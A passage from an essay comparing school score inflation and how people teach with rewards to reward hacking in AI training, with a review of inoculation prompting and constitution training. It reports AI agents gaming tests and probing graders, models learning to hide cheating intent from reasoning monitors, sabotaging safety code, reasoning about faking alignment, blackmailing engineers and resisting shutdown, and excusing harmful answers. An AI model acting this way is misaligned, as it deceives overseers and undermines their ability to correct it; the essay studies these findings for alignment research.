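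Such answers show that a model can classify the behaviour correctly when asked, but not that the same judgment played any part when it acted. It can also be unclear whether a model treats a test as real. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that, after an incident with an Anthropic model, AISI's researchers said they did not yet know when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world.

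AI training most resembles schooling in its selection pressure. If schools promote the teachers whose classes score highest, coaching can spread even if nobody intends to mislead. Similarly, GRPO makes an exploit more common if it scores above the group's average, whether or not the model represents it as an exploit. Condor and Pardos's agent had no access to the rubric, so it could not have detected that "sound is more dense" was wrong by the experts' standards.

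The likeness is weaker when it comes to motives. Pupils may cheat because they are afraid of failing or want to go home, and they may stop because they feel guilty or hear that a classmate was caught. In GRPO, a penalty can affect the update only after the model has tried an exploit and the grader has detected it. If a model sometimes uses two exploits, and the grader always detects one and never detects the other, training will suppress the first and reinforce the second. A developer who watches only the detected cases will then think that the problem is going away.

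In-context warnings are closer to school rules, because the model can read them before it acts. When Kouremetis told models not to cheat, listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more after a warning. Some cheating also shifted from searching the web to probing the testing system.

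Seeing others caught may not deter agents from cheating either. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which agents could see their teammates' work. When told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated before there was any earlier work to copy. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. Most agents also copied a cheat labeled "rejected", which still showed them a method.

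Agents seem to respond to whether an honest solution is available. *Principled interpretability of reward hacking* tested GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro in noughts and crosses and chess against a computer. The models cheated less when they had a workable alternative and more as the alternative got worse. In AISI's most extreme case, a mistake in the set-up made the task impossible, and the model's persistent attempts to cheat set off a security alert. This resembles the behaviour of the frustrated pupils who game their maths software, but it does not show that the models were frustrated. Dishonest methods may be the only ones left that seem likely to work.

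### Audits, variety, lower stakes and human review

An audit test is the most direct way to find inflation. Developers can use held-out checks in the same way, but the checks have to vary whatever the developers hope the model will generalize across. In the earlier SDPO results, most of Qwen3-8B's gain on the training problems also appeared on held-back tests of those problems, but the model got no better at new problems. Holding back some tests would therefore have revealed only a small part of the inflation.

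A held-out check also has to stay out of training. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason. If developers repeatedly choose whichever version of a model does best on a check, the check becomes a target even though no update uses it directly. In *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives*, Neal (2013) makes the related proposal that schools use separate tests for measuring pupils and for judging teachers. Keeping tests similar from year to year makes scores easier to compare but also makes coaching easier.

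Varying the tests can prevent some gaming. Suppose a coding task has 20 possible tests, and a program contains ready-made answers to ten of them but cannot solve the task. If the grader always uses the same five tests and the program has answers to them, it passes every time. If the grader draws five of the 20 at random, the program passes all five only 1.6% of the time. Random selection does not help with a gap that all the tests share, such as never checking whether the program deleted a file.

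Questions are probably easier to vary in model training than in schools. Koretz explains that new kinds of questions are expensive, make scores harder to compare from year to year and can lead to protests from teachers and parents. A pupil who gets an unusually hard paper may suffer for it, while a training run can average out such differences over many attempts. Developers still have to pay for good questions and make sure the checks are correct.

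Lowering the stakes may help schools, but removing formal penalties is not always enough. The first study to measure score inflation, in 1991, was done in a district where teachers felt strong pressure to raise scores but did not face the sanctions that later became common. Four years after the district changed its test, third-grade maths scores were still inflated by about half a school year.

In training, the closer counterpart to lowering the stakes is to optimize less, for example by stopping earlier or choosing from fewer answers, not to make rewards smaller. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so multiplying every reward by 100 leaves the advantages the same. A penalty for moving away from the original model has a similar purpose to optimizing less, but in experiments by Gao and colleagues, it gave no better quality at a given distance from that model than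 stopping early did.

Human review can catch problems that a fixed test misses. *Alignment, high stakes, and the inflation of test scores* (Koretz, 2005) recommends giving professional judgment a role again, using several measures, and setting targets that schools can reach. AISI uses another model to look for suspicious runs and has people read the transcripts, much as Jacob and Levitt used software to find suspicious classes before retesting them. But this kind of review can still miss cheating. In an analysis of earlier tests, NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm every case of successful cheating it reported, but warned that its search tool might have missed some.

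When a reviewer's verdict is used as a reward, it becomes another proxy that a model can learn to game. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to check another's written reasoning for signs of cheating, and it caught many cases. When they penalized the monitored model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to leave the intention out and often went on cheating. They therefore advised developers not to use such a monitor's verdicts directly in training, even though this means accepting some bad behaviour they could otherwise try to penalize.

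## What a learner concludes from a reward

A two-year-old who gets a sweet for using the toilet could conclude that using the toilet is a good way to get sweets, or that it must be the right thing to do because Mum and Dad gave a sweet for it. Mark Ho, Michael Littman, Fiery Cushman and Joseph Austerweil based two hypotheses on this difference. People may use rewards as reinforcement, expecting the learner to collect as much reward as possible, or as communication, expecting the learner to work out what the teacher wants.

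If the lesson is a single action, both kinds of learner end up doing the same thing, but they can behave very differently when a task has several steps.

### The dog that stays outside

In the researchers' main example, an owner wants a dog called Fido to walk along a path into the house without trampling the flowerbeds. Suppose the path takes four steps. The owner praises each of the first three steps (worth 0.5) and gives Fido a biscuit for entering the house (worth 1). Each step onto a flowerbed earns a scolding (−0.5), and stepping off the flowerbeds earns praise (0.5). The owner ignores steps back along the path. Fido then earns:

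| What Fido does | Steps | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walks straight home | 4 | 3 × 0.5 + 1 = 2.5 |
| Steps back and forward again three times, then goes home | 10 | 2.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 4.0 |
| Loops once through the flowerbeds, then goes home | 10 | 2.5 + 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 3.5 |

Fido will walk straight home if it takes praise to mean "that was the right step." If it instead tries to get as much reward as possible, it will go back and forth, and with no limit on the number of steps it will never go indoors, because going indoors ends the rewards.

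The simulated cyclist that rode in circles had the same problem. In both cases, the remedy is to punish each detour enough to cancel its rewards. People who mean their rewards as reinforcement should avoid creating loops that earn net reward, but people who mean them as communication have no reason to avoid them.

### How people train virtual dogs

*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) showed 39 people a series of cartoon dogs, each making one move on a grid like Fido's. People responded on a scale from a mild shock (−1) through scolding, no response and praise to a few treats (+1). Each person's total for the six moves of the flowerbed loop averaged +1.20, and the total was positive for 36 of the 39 people. Only one person's responses suited a dog that maximises reward. Seventeen people rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones. Another 17 rewarded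 nearly any move that stayed on the path, even in the wrong direction, so a dog could have earned treats by pacing up and down.

In a second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight rounds. The dog improved on a fixed schedule whatever they did, then walked the loop in the last round. By then people had reduced their rewards somewhat, but 24 of the 37 still gave the dog a net positive reward for walking the loop.

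Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, reported these experiments again and added several more. One addressed the objection that praise and scolding are words, so people naturally use them to communicate. Of 80 new participants, 40 could give only shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits, and the other 40 could give only scolding and praise. Profitable loops appeared in the responses of 36 people in the first group and 35 in the second.

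In the most informative experiment, 180 people trained simulated dogs that learned from their feedback. Each dog was controlled by one of six learning programs. Four programs maximised reward, and the other two treated feedback as evidence about which moves the trainer wanted. People taught all six to stay on the path, but they could reliably teach the whole task, which included entering the house, only to the latter two. The reward-maximising dogs stayed outside and collected rewards. People could see this happening for ten rounds, but they did not reduce their rewards for these dogs any more than for the others. All six programs learned the task from a simulated trainer that rewarded only entering the house and punished wrong turns.

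Ho and colleagues conclude that people are strongly biased towards using rewards as communication. Their results could also mean that people find it hard to design rewards a learner cannot exploit. The researchers who trained the cyclist were specialists, and they too designed a reward that the learner could exploit.

Sarin and Cushman (2023), in *Exploring Teaching with Evaluative Feedback*, report a result that this explanation does not cover. They asked 243 people to guide a partner, who was really a computer program, towards one of 64 objects that differed in six features, such as shape and colour. People could respond only on a five-point scale from "very bad" (−2) to "very good" (+2). The partner's first choice had no features right, the second had the right shape, and the third had the right shape and colour. The fourth choice always had two features right, but which two varied. When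 the partner kept the right shape and found one new feature, the average response was −0.27. When it found two new features but lost both the shape and the colour, the average was −1.32. All the fourth choices were equally close to the target, so people were apparently responding to what they thought their partner had understood.

These are studies of how adults teach, and they don't show that children interpret rewards in the same way. Some evidence about learners comes from older research, cited by Sarin and Cushman, which found that people draw different conclusions about their own ability from the same feedback, depending on whether the teacher already knew how able they were. For example, a pupil who hears "Brilliant!" for an easy sum may wonder whether the teacher had low expectations of them.

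### Honey, bees and mentors

In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue that learning from people should differ from learning from the physical world. Someone who finds honey in a hive learns where honey is, and someone who gets stung learns to be careful, but neither the honey nor the sting is a message. If the honey runs out, it makes sense to stop going there.

A teacher often knows something that the learner doesn't, so a sensible learner can learn from praise as well as enjoy it. In one example, a mentor praises Allen for writing short, clear sentences, but stops reading his work after he graduates. If Allen had written that way only because he enjoyed the praise, he would go back to his old style. But he may keep writing clearly if he has concluded that clear sentences lead to something else he wants, or if he has adopted the mentor's taste and now enjoys clear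 writing himself.

This argument is theoretical, so we can't use it to estimate how often real pupils respond like Allen. In 2003 the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole showed how offering a reward can also suggest that a task is unpleasant, since nobody needs to pay people to do something they would enjoy. This may be another reason why the nursery-school children who had expected an award drew less.

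### Programs that interpret their trainers

Early programs that learned from human trainers usually turned each response into a number, such as +1 for approval and −1 for disapproval. In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) objected that the meaning of a response depends on the trainer's habits. When a trainer only rewards correct actions, for example, silence is a sign of a mistake. In their studies, 125 of 227 people usually rewarded correct actions and said nothing about wrong ones. Another 93 usually responded to both, six mostly just punished errors, and three rarely responded at all.

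Their algorithm, strategy-aware Bayesian learning (SABL), calculates how strong a sign it is. Suppose a dog has four possible moves, so before any feedback each has a 25% chance of being the right one. The trainer misjudges 10% of moves, rewards 90% of those that seem right and punishes 10% of those that seem wrong. The chance of silence is then:

after a right move: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%

after a wrong move: 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%

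If the dog makes a move and the trainer says nothing, the chance that the move was right falls to

(0.25 × 0.18) / (0.25 × 0.18 + 0.75 × 0.82) ≈ 7%

A program that ignores silence, or counts it as a reward of zero, misses most of this information.

Loftin and colleagues had people train a cartoon dog to run towards rats that came from twelve places. A program called SABL learned all twelve responses in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two programs that treated feedback as a number. In a second study, a version of SABL that also inferred the trainer's habits succeeded in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL itself. The second study recruited only from dog-training forums, so SABL's drop from 53% to 23% suggests that success depends a good deal on who does the training.

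Trainers also tend to praise a beginner for a move they would take for granted in an expert. To account for this, James MacGlashan and colleagues proposed a method in 2017 that treats feedback not as a reward but as an advantage, a measure of how much better a move is than the learner's usual behavior.

RLHF only partly treats feedback as something to interpret. The reward model treats each human choice as imperfect evidence of what people prefer, but the policy is then trained to get the highest score it can. Because raters usually compare finished answers, the policy can't build up reward by repeating intermediate steps. It can still exploit the reward model's mistakes. Preference pairs also leave out the raters' reasons, which are a large part of what feedback communicates.

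RLHF can nevertheless be described as a kind of inference. In 2022 Tomasz Korbak and colleagues pointed out that the formula for the best policy under a penalty, π ∝ π₀ × e^(r/β), has the same form as Bayes' rule. The original model corresponds to the prior belief, and the reward corresponds to the evidence. But this inference is about which answers to give, and the formula has no term for the teacher's aims, which a child or SABL would try to infer.

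### What models learn from rewarded cheating

Even so, models sometimes behave as if they had drawn a broad conclusion from narrow training. In 2025 Mia Taylor and colleagues built School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of over a thousand examples of harmless cheating. Each prompt states how the answer will be graded, and the answer exploits that method. For instance, if the grader counts words like "grateful" in a thank-you note, the note is stuffed with them.

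The researchers trained GPT-4.1 and three smaller models to imitate these answers. The models then cheated on other kinds of task and, when given a choice of graders, tended to choose those who knew less. GPT-4.1 also changed in ways unrelated to grading. It wrote fantasies about ruling as a dictator, advised a user to poison her husband and tried to avoid being shut down. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow fault makes a model behave badly much more widely.

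That experiment used imitation, so it shows what models can learn from examples of cheating but not from being rewarded for it. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied rewards directly. They first gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a program exit early with a success code so that the tests appear to pass. Then they trained it with RL on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that were vulnerable to these tricks.

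Once the model learned to cheat, it also did worse on tests for other kinds of bad behaviour. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, half of its responses included reasoning about pretending to be aligned. Ordinary RLHF afterwards made it behave well in chat-like conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

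The model had not discovered the tricks by itself, and the developers had picked tasks where cheating worked, so these percentages don't measure how common the problem is in normal training. But the basic effect does not depend on Anthropic's private tasks, because *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reproduced it in a simple public environment, with four or five training runs for each condition. Learning to cheat also increased misalignment there, and training in an environment without the loopholes reduced it.

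### Telling the model that cheating is allowed

Removing every loophole is difficult. An easier remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers ask for the unwanted behaviour during training and omit the request when people use the model. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments, telling the model that cheating was acceptable reduced misalignment by 75–90%, even though the model cheated more than 99% of the time in training.

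Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) give a simpler demonstration in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained GPT-4.1 on correct answers to maths questions, written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally, a model trained on these answers picks up both habits. When the researchers added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training prompt and removed it after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. When they used an instruction about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish in ordinary lower case.

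They then used "You are a malicious, evil assistant" as the training prompt for three sets of examples that cause emergent misalignment, including School of Reward Hacks. This greatly reduced the misalignment in all three. The prompt's meaning mattered. For a set of insecure code, a prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked, but a very similar one that didn't mention them failed. This fits an earlier finding that insecure code causes less misalignment if the user says it is for teaching.

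Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction in the prompt makes the behaviour less surprising, so training has less to change. The size of the update supports this, because in imitation too, a token that is already likely gets only a small push, equal to 1 minus its current probability. Suppose a token begins a cheat, and the model would write it 2% of the time without the instruction and 90% with it. The first push is then 0.98 without the instruction and 0.10 with it.

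Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea in four settings. In one, the researchers trained a small model entirely on programs that passed the visible test by cheating. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model wrote correct programs more often after training than before, perhaps because it still learned correct syntax from the cheating examples. Prompts that brought out more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally gave better protection against it. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.90, but the researchers could not measure a correlation for one model, which did not follow the instructions.

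The method is fragile. In an experiment on sycophancy, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". According to Anthropic's blog post about the research, more passes through the training examples sometimes weakened the protection.

Inoculation may also hide a behaviour instead of preventing it. Tan and colleagues could still bring out broad misalignment in some of their models with a benign system prompt about writing code. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) likewise warns that emergent misalignment can survive common remedies and reappear only in certain contexts. A developer who tests a model only with ordinary prompts may therefore think the problem has gone.

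### Reasons and cases

If a model can learn more from cheating than its trainers intended, it might also learn more from good behaviour when the training includes the reasons for it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They wanted to stop models from blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down, as earlier models had sometimes done in fictional scenarios.

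Training on similar scenarios with good endings improved the model's score on the test but not on separate audits, much as coaching raised school test scores without raising NAEP scores. Training the model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas worked better. It reduced the model's misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though those dilemmas were quite different from the test scenarios. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

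This does not isolate the effect of reasons, because advice, stories and test scenarios differ in many other ways. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) made a closer comparison between training small Qwen models on examples of a behaviour and training them on the reason for it. Reasons carried over better to new situations. The behaviours were putting the final answer in a box, showing concern for animals and resisting shutdown. Developers normally want to prevent resistance to shutdown, so reasons may help both good and bad habits carry over.

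Giving a model reasons for its rules may offer little protection if later rewards favour breaking them. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested this with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. They wrote three constitutions with the same five rules, which included avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. One gave no reasons for the rules, one gave only the reason that the constitution assigned them, and one derived the other rules from a rule about supporting America. They trained models on these constitutions using documents, example answers and RL, then rewarded the models for breaking the rules.

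In one experiment, the models earned rewards for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. The original gpt-oss-20b went from 8% harmful answers to 82% in 60 training steps. The models trained on constitutions reached 60% by then and had nearly caught up after 120 steps. The reasons made little difference. The rule against harm did not cause the delay, because a model trained without that rule learned just as slowly. In another experiment, on programming tasks, the constitutions did not stop the models from learning to cheat.

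Some of the earlier training did survive. After learning to cheat at programming, the models trained on constitutions still cheated less than gpt-oss-20b on the written tasks in School of Reward Hacks. The experiment is also a rather weak test of whether giving reasons helps, since America's interests are an odd basis for refusing to help someone make a weapon, and a larger model might make better use of a good explanation. Khursheed and colleagues studied whether good behaviour survives rewards for the opposite, whereas Kutasov and colleagues studied whether it spreads to new situations.

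Still, developers can't rely on good behaviour to carry over to new situations. In December 2026, seven months after the encouraging results in *Teaching Claude Why*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Those results and Lindsey's account can both be true if some kinds of training carry over well and most do not.

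### A teacher's purpose or a shared feature

Inoculation prompting works much as we might expect a similar request to work with a child. If a head teacher asks a pupil to try to cheat in a mock exam so that the school can find the weak points, the pupil has no reason to conclude that the school approves of cheating. A pupil who cheats unasked and wins a prize for it might well conclude that it does.

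The pupil reaches that conclusion by thinking about the head teacher's purpose. A weight update involves no such reasoning and strengthens whatever in the network made the rewarded output likely. Suppose a model's tendency to cheat depends partly on a feature (a pattern of internal activity) that it learned in pretraining from text about dishonest people. Rewarding the model for cheating could strengthen that feature and make the model more likely to lie about other things. If the prompt asks the model to cheat, the output may depend more on features for following instructions, and strengthening those does less harm.

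This explanation is plausible, but these experiments don't prove it. The experiments also aren't fully consistent with the idea that models interpret a message. If what a reward teaches depends on what the model believes about cheating, changing the belief should change the result. *Shallow Beliefs* tested this by training models on documents meant to break the link between cheating and other misbehaviour. The models' answers to questions suggested that they had accepted the new belief, but learning to cheat still made them misaligned. An inoculation prompt still worked on the same models.

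Teaching a model new associations can have more effect than trying to change old ones. Tan and colleagues trained a model to answer in Spanish when the prompt was "You are Bob" and in capitals when it was "You are Alice". When they then used these prompts as inoculations, "You are Bob" worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish, but "You are Alice" had a much weaker effect than an instruction to use capitals. *Shallow Beliefs* also steered what a model learned from RL by first teaching it a new association. So what a model has already learned can affect how it generalizes from rewards, but researchers can't yet predict how.

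Models that write out their reasoning can also appear to interpret a reward. After the RL on disguised harmful requests, the models trained on constitutions gave 92% of their harmful answers after arguing that their rules did not apply. One described a shiv, a homemade knife, as "just a small weapon". After the same RL, the original gpt-oss-20b argued this way for only 34% of its harmful answers. A child who had won prizes for breaking a rule might make similar excuses, perhaps after concluding that the adults did not mean the rule. But RL reinforces the reasoning before a rewarded answer as well as the answer itself. A model that has learned to cite its rules may refuse unless it first finds an excuse, so training would favour excuses even if the model had drawn no conclusion about what its trainers wanted.
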